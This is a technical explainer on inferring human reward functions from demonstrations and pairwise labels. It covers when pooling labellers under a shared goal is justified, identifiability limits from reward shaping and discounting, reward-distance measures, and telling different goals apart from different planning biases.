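# Whether an inferred human reward holds across people and tasks, and how to test that people share a goal

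## What it means to infer a reward, and what "the same goal" can mean

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from their behaviour, instead of following an objective an engineer wrote by hand. The behaviour comes in two main forms. A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, such as driving a car or playing a game. A pairwise label is a person's statement that one of two outputs is better than the other, and developers of language models collect many such labels to train their systems. The system uses either form to learn a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher the more the person wants that outcome.

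One person rarely supplies enough data, so researchers usually pool many people's data and fit a single reward function to it. They usually justify this by saying that everyone had the same goal, because everyone had the same points rule or written instructions. But "the same goal" can mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Most methods describe an outcome by its features, which are measurable properties such as the speed of a car or the length of an answer. If x is the list of features and w is the list of reward weights, one per feature, the reward is w·x, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians,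 and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well.

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from the driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem, which starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Because a task unfolds over time, the method adds up the rewards from all the steps, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, represents how much the demonstrator (the person whose actions serve as data) cares about later steps. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99,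 but only about a tenth of one per cent at γ = 0.5.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin. Some mixture of the listed policies then has almost the same discounted feature totals as the demonstrator, and so earns almost the same reward whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng point out that the algorithm therefore need not recover the true weights. A machine can copy a driver closely using the wrong weights, so good imitation is weak evidence of what the driver wants.

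People also make mistakes, and the inference has to allow for them. The choice model is the assumed rule that turns a reward into actions or labels, including any planning, foresight and error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one rule can cover both demonstrations and labels. Under this rule, a person picks option c from a set with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and β is the person's consistency. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. In a pairwise comparison, the set contains the two outputs shown. In a demonstration, it contains every course of action the person could have taken. Nobody observes that set, so the researcher may get it wrong and infer the reward less accurately.

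### Rewards from pairwise labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews the field from a statistical point of view and takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The labeller (the person who says which output is better) preferred the longer answer.

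With only two options, the rule from Jeon and colleagues reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β w·Δx)

Here Δx is the features of A minus the features of B, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns a reward difference of zero into a probability of one half and large differences into probabilities near 0 or 1. Fitting the model is a logistic regression on feature differences, which searches for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. In language models, the network computes the features from the question and the answer, and they rarely have names. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several systems, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3.

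In this model, the labeller's errors help show how much better one option is than another. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) compares a perfectly consistent labeller with one who sometimes mixes up options of similar value. The perfect labeller always picks A over B, so nobody can tell whether A is slightly or vastly better. The imperfect labeller sometimes picks B, and the frequency of those picks shows that the gap is small. The size of the estimated weights therefore depends on the choice model the analyst uses to interpret the errors.

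### Three labellers with one instruction

Suppose three people are told to reward accuracy and brevity in a model's answers. These two features can conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. One unit of accuracy is one more correct fact, and one unit of brevity is 100 fewer words. An analyst fixes β at 1, fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's labels, and gets the weights below. The last two columns show the probability of choosing answer A when A contains one more correct fact than B but is longer.

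| Labeller | Estimated weights (accuracy, brevity) | A is 150 words longer, Δx = (1, −1.5) | A is 50 words longer, Δx = (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | (2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Labeller 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Labeller 3 | (1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.62 |

For labeller 1 and the longer version of A, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62. Labellers 1 and 2 both count one correct fact as worth 200 words, so they have the same trade-off direction, meaning the set of ratios between the weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves this direction unchanged. Labeller 2 follows it less closely, as someone half as consistent would. Labeller 3 counts a fact as worth only 100 words, and so leans towards B when the extra fact adds 150 words.

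An analyst could easily miss this, as the last column shows. When A is only 50 words longer, all three labellers lean towards A, and labeller 3 looks like a slightly more careless version of labeller 2. Labeller 3 prefers the opposite answer from the other two only in comparisons where an extra fact adds between 100 and 200 words.

### Four claims in one phrase

"They had the same goal" may mean that an experimenter or employer gave people the same objective, as a points rule or written instructions. This is the only claim an experimenter can check directly, but it reveals little about the weights. All three labellers above are following their instruction, since it did not say how to trade facts against words. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng observe that a reward may be easy to state in English ("personal happiness", for a driver) but hard to write as a function of the situation. People may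 also interpret the same instructions differently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier work on annotation in which disagreement reflected ambiguous wording, subjective reading or differing values rather than mere error. A points rule is more precise because it states the weights, though a player may still care about effort or boredom, which earn no points.

"The same goal" may also mean that people have the same trade-off direction. This is closest to what most people mean by wanting the same thing. Labellers 1 and 2 share a trade-off direction, but labeller 3 has a different one.

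A stronger reading of "the same goal" also requires people to be equally consistent, meaning equally likely to go against their own reward when the stakes are equal. Differences in expertise, attention and fatigue make this doubtful for a large workforce. Consistency may also vary within one person. Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others.

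Finally, people may share a choice model, meaning that the same kind of rule turns their rewards into labels. One candidate, Bradley–Terry, can be tested because it requires odds to multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that scoring each answer can reproduce the observed preferences if and only if the odds multiply in this way. Otherwise, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two groups with identical preferences can therefore get different fitted rewards because they labelled different pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses another choice model, in which a labeller gathers a limited amount of information before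 answering and may lean towards a default. Such labels can vary a great deal and still carry almost no information about what the labeller would want on reflection.

Fitting one set of weights and one value of β to everyone requires three of these claims to be true: people share a trade-off direction, they are equally consistent, and they follow the same choice model, which must also be the one the analyst wrote down. Giving everyone the same instructions is neither necessary nor sufficient. Scale-only pooling, a weaker method, fits one trade-off direction to everyone but lets consistency vary between people.

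The shared-goal assumption is that people assigned the same objective act or judge by the same reward weights, up to scale. It is needed because an experimenter can check that people were assigned the same objective, but pooling requires that they share reward weights. Even if the assumption is true, it supports only scale-only pooling, in which people's reward weights differ only in scale, and only if the same choice model is correct for everyone.

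Standard practice with language models goes further. Liu and colleagues state that the usual Bradley–Terry model implicitly treats all annotators as sharing one latent preference mechanism, so the probability of a label doesn't depend on who gives it. They add that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note that the developers of three widely cited projects modelled all the feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time.

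That rate of disagreement does not by itself refute a shared goal. Two labellers with the same weights and the same consistency, who each pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, will disagree on 32 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). To refute a shared goal, people would have to disagree in a pattern that random error around one reward could not produce.

Freedman and colleagues drop the assumption that labellers are equally consistent but keep the other assumptions. In their framework, every labeller has the same underlying utility function, and labels differ because expertise or context differs. They set aside disagreement about values as a separate problem. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) takes the same approach with crowdworkers and allows β to be as low as −1 for workers who tend to pick the worse item. In such models, the labels depend only on the product of β and the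 reward difference, so data alone cannot determine the absolute size of either.

The two kinds of mismatch also have different effects. Labellers 1 and 2 tend to prefer the same answer in every possible pair, so mixing their labels changes the apparent strength of the preference without reversing it. Where labeller 1's reward difference is 0.5, the average of the two behaves like a single person with 75 per cent of labeller 1's consistency. Where the difference is 4, this falls to 65 per cent, so no single β fits both cases. Adding labeller 3 changes which answer is preferred overall on some pairs, and with enough people like labeller 3, the pooled reward would favour the shorter answer in the 150-word case.

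### Other people and other tasks

Researchers want a reward, rather than just a record of behaviour, largely because a reward might hold beyond the data. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a car's policy, learned for the traffic the demonstrator met, can become useless if the environment responds even slightly differently. The reward still applies, and the car can compute a new policy from it. They add that another agent can use the learned reward unchanged if it has the same environment and goals. This argument concerns a change of setting with the goal held fixed, and gives no reason to expect that a second person shares that goal.

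Transfer is the success of a reward inferred in one setting at predicting or guiding behaviour in another, so it can mean transfer between tasks or between people. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses the same mathematical model for one person who performs a series of tasks and for several people who attempt the same task with different preferences and biases. In the paper's simulations, each task had its own reward and supplied one demonstration of 50 steps. A method that assumed one common reward got slowly worse as the number of tasks grew, while a method that treated the rewards as different but related improved. The simulated demonstrators followed a rule of the same form as the one the analysts assumed, so the result shows how wrongly assuming a common reward affects performance when everything else in the model is right.

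In practice, an inferred reward can fail to carry over to other people even if it carries over to other tasks, and vice versa. Suppose the three labellers move from written answers to replies that a phone assistant reads aloud. If each keeps the same weights as before, a reward inferred from labeller 1 would carry over to labeller 1's new task but still mispredict labeller 3. Suppose instead that all three shared the weights (2, 1) for written answers, and all now weigh brevity twice as heavily as accuracy because listening is slow. One person's reward would then predict the others within either task, but would not carry over from one task to the other. An experiment needs more than one person to detect the first failure and more than one task to detect the second.

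## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about reward weights

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, interpreted through the assumed choice model, leave only one candidate. Few kinds of data make a reward identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function that turns a reward into observations. If two rewards lead to the same observations, no amount of that data can separate them, and a learning algorithm may return either. An analyst can therefore compare two people's inferred weights only in the respects that the data determine. Any other difference may come from the algorithm rather than the people.

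### What labels leave open

A pairwise label depends on the difference between two answers' rewards, so it isn't affected by anything that adds equally to both. The labels stay the same if we add 5 to the reward of every answer, or if we reward something that both answers in a pair always share, such as the subject of the question.

Labels also don't determine the scale of the weights, because they depend only on the product βw. An analyst can compare the ratios between labeller 1's weights with the ratios between labeller 3's, but labeller 1's larger weights are not evidence that labeller 1 cares more about accuracy than labeller 2 does. Some theorems appear to determine the scale, but they assume that the analyst already knows β. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles don't determine the scale either.

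The ratios between weights can be identified only if the pairs vary enough. Suppose that in every pair the longer answer has one extra fact per 100 extra words. All the feature differences are then multiples of (1, −1), so the labels depend only on the accuracy weight minus the brevity weight. Someone with weights (4, 3) would label exactly as labeller 1 does, despite valuing a fact at only 133 words. Adding pairs in which the longer answer has one extra fact per 50 extra words would separate the two. In general, there must be as many linearly independent feature differences as there are weights. Estimating separate weights for each labeller on the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 would take at least 768 suitable pairs from every labeller, and many more in practice because labellers make errors.

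### Reward shaping

A further problem with demonstrations is that people act partly for the sake of what happens later. Suppose employees decide each evening whether to sign up for a desk in the office the next day. The manager thanks those who sign up, and the others work at home. The reward has two features, a day in the office and an evening of signing up. Ana enjoys the office and is indifferent to the thanks. Ben doesn't mind where he works but likes the thanks. Cara dislikes the office but likes the thanks a great deal.

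Signing up brings the thanks now and a day in the office tomorrow, which the employee discounts by γ. Tomorrow's location has no effect on later options. With β = 1, the log-odds of signing up (the logarithm of the probability of signing up divided by the probability of not doing so) are therefore

w_signup + γ w_office

The table shows what each of them does when γ is 0.5, when γ is 0.9, and when γ is 0.5 but half of all desk requests fail. The last column shows how often each would, if asked, pick an office day over an otherwise similar home day.

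| Employee | Weights (office, signing up) | Signs up, γ = 0.5 | Signs up, γ = 0.9 | Signs up, half of requests fail | Picks the office day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Ben | (0, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Cara | (−2, 1.5) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

At γ = 0.5, all three sign up on 62 per cent of evenings, whether they are at home or in the office that day. Years of records would not show that Ana likes the office and Cara dislikes it.

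Ana's and Cara's rewards differ by reward shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Setting Φ to 3 for the office and 0 for home turns Ana's reward into Cara's. This adds 1.5 for signing up and subtracts 3 for the day in the office, and the two changes cancel because a loss of 3 tomorrow counts as 1.5 tonight. Over a longer period, each added γΦ(s′) cancels with the discounted −Φ(s′) from the next step, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the person's actions cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

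Comparisons of single steps avoid this problem because there is no later step in which the added terms could cancel. The three employees' answers in the last column of the table differ widely. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, down to single moves, rule out shaping entirely if β is known, whereas comparisons of complete courses of action from the starting state do not. The labeller must also judge the step without counting what it leads to. A label comparing two finished answers from a language model is a single-step comparison if nothing follows the answer. The analyst can then ignore shaping and needs only feature differences that span all the features.

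### One policy, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much demonstrations leave open in general. In their model, a demonstrator in state s picks action a with probability π(a|s), proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Here λ is 1/β, and Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The value V(s) of a state is what the demonstrator can expect from there on, including a small bonus for varied actions that produces the exponential rule. In this model, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

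r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. With unlimited data, an observer knows π and T but not the value function v. Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of v gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is the best one and v is its value function. The observer sees how much better one action is than another in the same state, but cannot tell how much of the advantage comes at once and how much comes later.

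Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n values remain free. The office task has four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two free values. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the potential that separates Ana from Cara.

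An algorithm that returns a single answer has to choose v somehow. Cao and colleagues point out that one popular family of methods in effect treats v as constant, which is equivalent to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future. Such a method would give all three employees Ben's weights. An analyst could then mistake the algorithm's built-in assumption for evidence that the employees share a goal.

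This theorem assumes that λ and γ are known. If λ is unknown, multiplying both it and the reward by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so demonstrations have the same scale ambiguity as labels. Error-free demonstrators reveal even less, for the same reason as error-free labellers. For example, their behaviour always fits a reward that is the same everywhere, because that reward makes every action best.

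### Why more people in the same task do not help

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a second demonstrator resolves the ambiguity. They assume that both demonstrators have the same reward and the same λ, but allow them to face different dynamics or have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues' formula must then give the same reward for both people, which means that for every action a

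(I − γ₁T¹ₐ)v¹ − (I − γ₂T²ₐ)v² = λ log π²(a|·) − λ log π¹(a|·)

Here the superscripts 1 and 2 label the demonstrators, Tₐ is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The observer knows the right-hand side and has to find v¹ and v², which together contain 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Stacking the equations for all the actions gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, whose rank is the number of independent equations. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at least one unknown always remains. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to this constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition, but the rank condition is easier to check by computer.

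Now suppose both people act in the same task with the same discount factor, as they would in most experiments that pool demonstrations. The right half of the matrix is then the left half with its sign reversed. It adds no independent columns, so the rank is at most |S|. That limit is 2 for the office task, where the condition requires 3, and 100 for a grid of 100 squares, where the condition requires 199.

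Recruiting more people for the same task does not reduce the shortfall in rank. With N people, the corresponding matrix has rank (N − 1)|S|, but the required rank is N|S| − 1, so it is always |S| − 1 short.

Extra people reduce sampling error. An analyst can estimate the log-odds of signing up with a typical error of about 0.2 from 100 evenings, and about 0.02 from 10,000. This gives a very precise value for w_signup + 0.5 w_office, but that value is the same for Ana, Ben and Cara. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for the one reward that a least-squares rule selects from all those that fit the policy. More data bring the estimate closer to that selected reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's own.

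Pooled demonstrations from one task can therefore provide evidence against a shared goal more easily than evidence for it. Under the assumed choice model, two people whose policies differ by more than sampling error must differ in reward, consistency or discount factor. But their rewards may be as different as Ana's and Cara's even if their policies agree.

### What does help

Different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. When half of desk requests fail, signing up brings the same thanks but only half the chance of an office day, and the three employees no longer behave alike. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares, where random steps replaced 40 per cent of the moves in one version and 20 per cent in the other. The two versions together met the rank condition, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with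 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, as the condition requires.

The analyst can also identify the reward weights from choices made under different discount factors, if those factors are known. Ana's log-odds are 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.9 at γ = 0.9, which gives two equations that only the weights (1, 0) satisfy. An experimenter can partly control the discount factor by giving the game a chance of ending after each round, so that players have reason to count later rounds for less, but it is harder to know how far ahead each player looks.

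Both remedies require the reward to be the same in both settings. If the data from the two settings come from different people, the analyst has to assume that they share a goal in order to estimate the reward. The equations offer a partial check, because sometimes no reward satisfies them, but a solution does not prove that the two people share a reward. It is safer to observe each person in both settings, estimate each person's reward, and only then compare people. The analyst still has to assume that each person's reward stays the same in both settings.

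Not knowing how consistent a person's choices are is a bigger problem here than in a single task, where it affects only the scale of the weights. Suppose Ana is half as consistent at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.5, so that her log-odds at γ = 0.9 are 0.45 instead of 0.9. An analyst who assumes equal consistency then gets weights of about −0.13 for the office and 0.56 for signing up, which make it appear that Ana slightly dislikes the office and signs up because she values the thanks.

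The two settings must also differ by a fair amount. With 10,000 evenings at each discount factor, the typical error in Ana's office weight is about 0.08 if the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and about 0.6 if they are 0.5 and 0.55. The rank is 3 in both cases, so the rank condition alone does not determine how accurate the estimate will be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that even when the condition is met, a reward inferred from a limited number of demonstrations may not carry over to another task, because the demonstrators' behaviour may be only nearly optimal under that reward.

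The third remedy is to restrict the reward to a few features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the shaping terms as a space with |S| dimensions, and behaviour leaves undetermined only the part of it that the permitted features can express. If no combination of the features amounts to shaping, one person's policy determines the weights up to scale, and shaping causes no problem when pooling people in the same task. The two features of the office task don't meet this condition, because subtracting 2 from the office weight and adding 1 to the signing-up weight is pure shaping at γ = 0.5.

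If the analyst drops the signing-up feature, the only office weight that fits is 1. That weight is correct for Ana, but the analyst would also assign it to Ben and Cara. Restricting the features makes the reward identifiable by assuming that people care only about the features that remain, and the analyst cannot test that assumption with data from the one task.

### Things that nobody can change

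An analyst cannot infer some parts of a reward from behaviour, however many people and environments they observe. Suppose Ana also gains 5 points on every sunny day. She cannot affect the weather, so she gets these points whatever she does, and they don't change her choices. An analyst can learn from her behaviour whether sunshine makes her keener to be in the office, but not how much she likes sunshine itself.

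Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if some variable changes independently of people's actions and everything else in the environment. They show this by adding a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable, which leaves the best policies the same. The result holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. In one of their simulations, wind pushed the demonstrator around a grid, with a different wind pattern in each environment. Demonstrators after the fourth added no information about the reward, which was still not identifiable.

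Restricting the features can help here too. In a model of a company that chooses how much to invest, productivity rises and falls regardless of the company's choices. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, short of the 799 that the condition required. They then limited the reward to output, existing capital and new investment. The enlarged matrix had the full rank of 803, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. None of these features rewards high productivity for its own sake. Where such a feature matters, people can provide the information missing from their choices by labelling states directly, for example by saying whether a sunny day is better than a rainy one.

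### Distances between rewards

Ana and Cara behave identically in the original task, but comparing their reward functions number by number would show large differences. To avoid this, two measures, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC, remove shaping and scale before comparing. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in 2020, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) analysed it and proposed an alternative.

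EPIC starts by replacing each reward R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, each drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If R contains a shaping term, the average contains the same term with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores constants and positive multiples, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for opposites.

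EPIC doesn't depend on the task's dynamics. With all states and actions equally likely, the distance between Ana's and Ben's rewards is 0.71, although the two behave identically in the original task. The average includes cases in which someone signs up for a desk and then works at home, which never happens in that task. It does happen when desk requests fail, and Ana and Ben then behave differently. A large EPIC distance can therefore reflect a difference in rewards that doesn't affect behaviour in the task at hand.

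STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses the environment's dynamics to compare two rewards. It removes shaping from each reward, averages the reward for each action over the states the action can lead to, divides by a measure of the reward's overall size, and takes the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that it sets upper and lower limits on the worst loss from pursuing one reward in place of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such guarantee. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

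For people in the same task, STARC ignores any differences in reward that their policies cannot determine in Cao and colleagues' model, so an arbitrary choice of value function cannot create a false difference. But the result applies only to that task. The STARC distance between Ana and Cara is 0 at γ = 0.5 but reaches its maximum at γ = 0.9, because Ana then leans towards the office and Cara towards home.

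Removing scale also removes differences in how strongly people care. If two employees both prefer the office in this task, one slightly and one strongly, STARC gives a distance of 0 between their rewards.

The distance between two rewards is also hard to estimate. Skalse and colleagues used their sampling method to compare a reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was 1.71. The method ranked the rewards it compared in the expected order, but an estimate of 0.90 between two people's rewards would not show that their goals differ. Showing a difference requires a statistical test that allows for differences in scale.

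Both measures also depend on the inferred rewards being correct. If Cara plans less far ahead than the analyst assumes, her inferred reward will be wrong, and the error can look like a difference in goals.

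## Telling a different goal from different skill, foresight or ways of judging

Every inferred reward depends on an assumed choice model, and the assumption may suit one person better than another. People's behaviour depends on both their reward and their choice model, and many combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour. So if an analyst applies one choice model to two people and infers different reward weights, they may have different goals, or they may have the same goal and differ in skill, foresight or way of judging.

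Few people would dispute the first premise. It is harder to say whether reasonable assumptions can rule out enough of the combinations to tell a different goal from a different way of pursuing the same goal.

### A prize now or a larger one later

Dev and Ella can each take a prize worth 1 now or wait three steps for a prize worth 3. They agree on what the prizes are worth but differ in patience. Dev's discount factor is 0.9, so the later prize is worth 3 × 0.9³ = 2.19 to him now, and he waits. Ella's is 0.6, so the later prize is worth 3 × 0.6³ = 0.65 to her now, and she takes the immediate prize.

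If an analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for both Ella and Dev, Ella should wait for any prize worth more than 1/0.729 = 1.37. She didn't wait, so the analyst wrongly concludes that she values the later prize below 1.37. By the same reasoning, the analyst concludes that Dev values it above 1.37, and so infers that they have different goals when they share one.

The problem remains when choices include random error. The table shows how often each person waits if they follow the exponential rule with β = 1, and what the analyst infers from unlimited data. It adds a third person, Farid, who is as impatient as Ella but values the later prize much more.

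| Person | Discount factor | True value of later prize | Probability of waiting | Value inferred assuming 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.9 | 3 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Ella | 0.6 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Farid | 0.6 | 10.1 | 0.77 | 3 |

Dev and Farid appear to share a goal, although Farid values the later prize more than three times as highly as Dev does. Equal inferred weights therefore do not prove that people share a goal. The wrong model also fits each person's choices perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

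A wrong choice model does less harm if it is wrong in the same way for everyone. If the analyst compared Ella with someone exactly like her, both would get the same wrong value, 0.89, and the analyst would still correctly conclude that they have the same value.

Varying the delay helps to expose the error. The analyst infers that the same prize is worth 2 to Ella when she has to wait one step and 0.26 when she has to wait six, so the assumed discount factor looks wrong. But the analyst could instead suppose that Ella dislikes waiting. With the discount factor still at 0.9, a prize worth 2.47 and a penalty of 0.43 for each step of waiting reproduce her choices at one and three steps exactly. At six steps, this account predicts that she waits 16 per cent of the time, whereas she actually waits 30 per cent. A third delay can therefore separate impatience from a dislike of waiting, but only because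 the analyst has assumed a simple form for each. If the penalty can differ from step to step, it can fit all three delays.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem in its most general form. They call the choice model a planner and ask which pairs of a planner and a reward fit an observed policy. They prove that every reward fits, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

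An analyst can therefore describe any two people as sharing a reward, whatever they do, by assigning them different planners. The analyst can also attribute the whole difference in their behavior to their goals, by choosing one planner that can produce both policies. Observing people in more environments resolves some of the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it may not resolve this ambiguity, because the planner is unknown in every environment.

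A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then describe three absurd pairs that always fit:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
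- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

A short program can build any of these absurd pairs from the person's policy. Every other pair that fits also contains the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces that policy. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits, provided the programming language can express these basic operations briefly.

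Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also doesn't show whether they like or dislike something. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the person's planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. For example, Ella could hate prizes and be bad at avoiding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that it would have to describe human biases in great detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

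Even among sensible explanations, simplicity may not be enough to distinguish a difference in goals from a difference in foresight. One shared prize value and two discount factors can explain Dev and Ella's behavior, but so can two prize values and one shared discount factor, and both explanations use three numbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions to rule out the absurd planners. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They also cite evidence that these judgements vary, including a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

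### Learning how people plan

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used simulated demonstrators to test two assumptions that might be mild enough to accept. The first is that we know what the person wants in some tasks, so that we can learn how they plan there and apply what we learn to other tasks. The second is that people are close to optimal, even if they have biases.

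They give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. A model in which people make only random errors cannot distinguish these explanations, and one in which people overvalue the near future might imply that the student enjoys writing late at night.

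The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned optimally. The other five each had one bias: one of two kinds of inconsistency over time, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors, for twelve in all. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each demonstrator's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

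The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over the twelve demonstrators. The last column shows how well each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the grid's walls moved.

| What the method assumes | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
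| Planning starts near optimal, then adapts to the data | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Optimal planning with random errors | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Optimal planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Nothing about rewards or near-optimality | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Both mild assumptions improved on the standard choice models. With neither assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet the method that made neither assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best. A model can therefore predict what someone will do in a new setting even when the reward it infers is completely wrong.

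The neural network also introduced errors. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned planners. The exact calculation also did well with most of the biased demonstrators that made no random errors, even though its assumptions were wrong for them. But it recovered only 8.7 per cent for an otherwise optimal demonstrator that made random errors, and it averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators. A model with slightly wrong assumptions can therefore beat a learned one, but it is hard to know in advance which wrong assumptions will have little effect.

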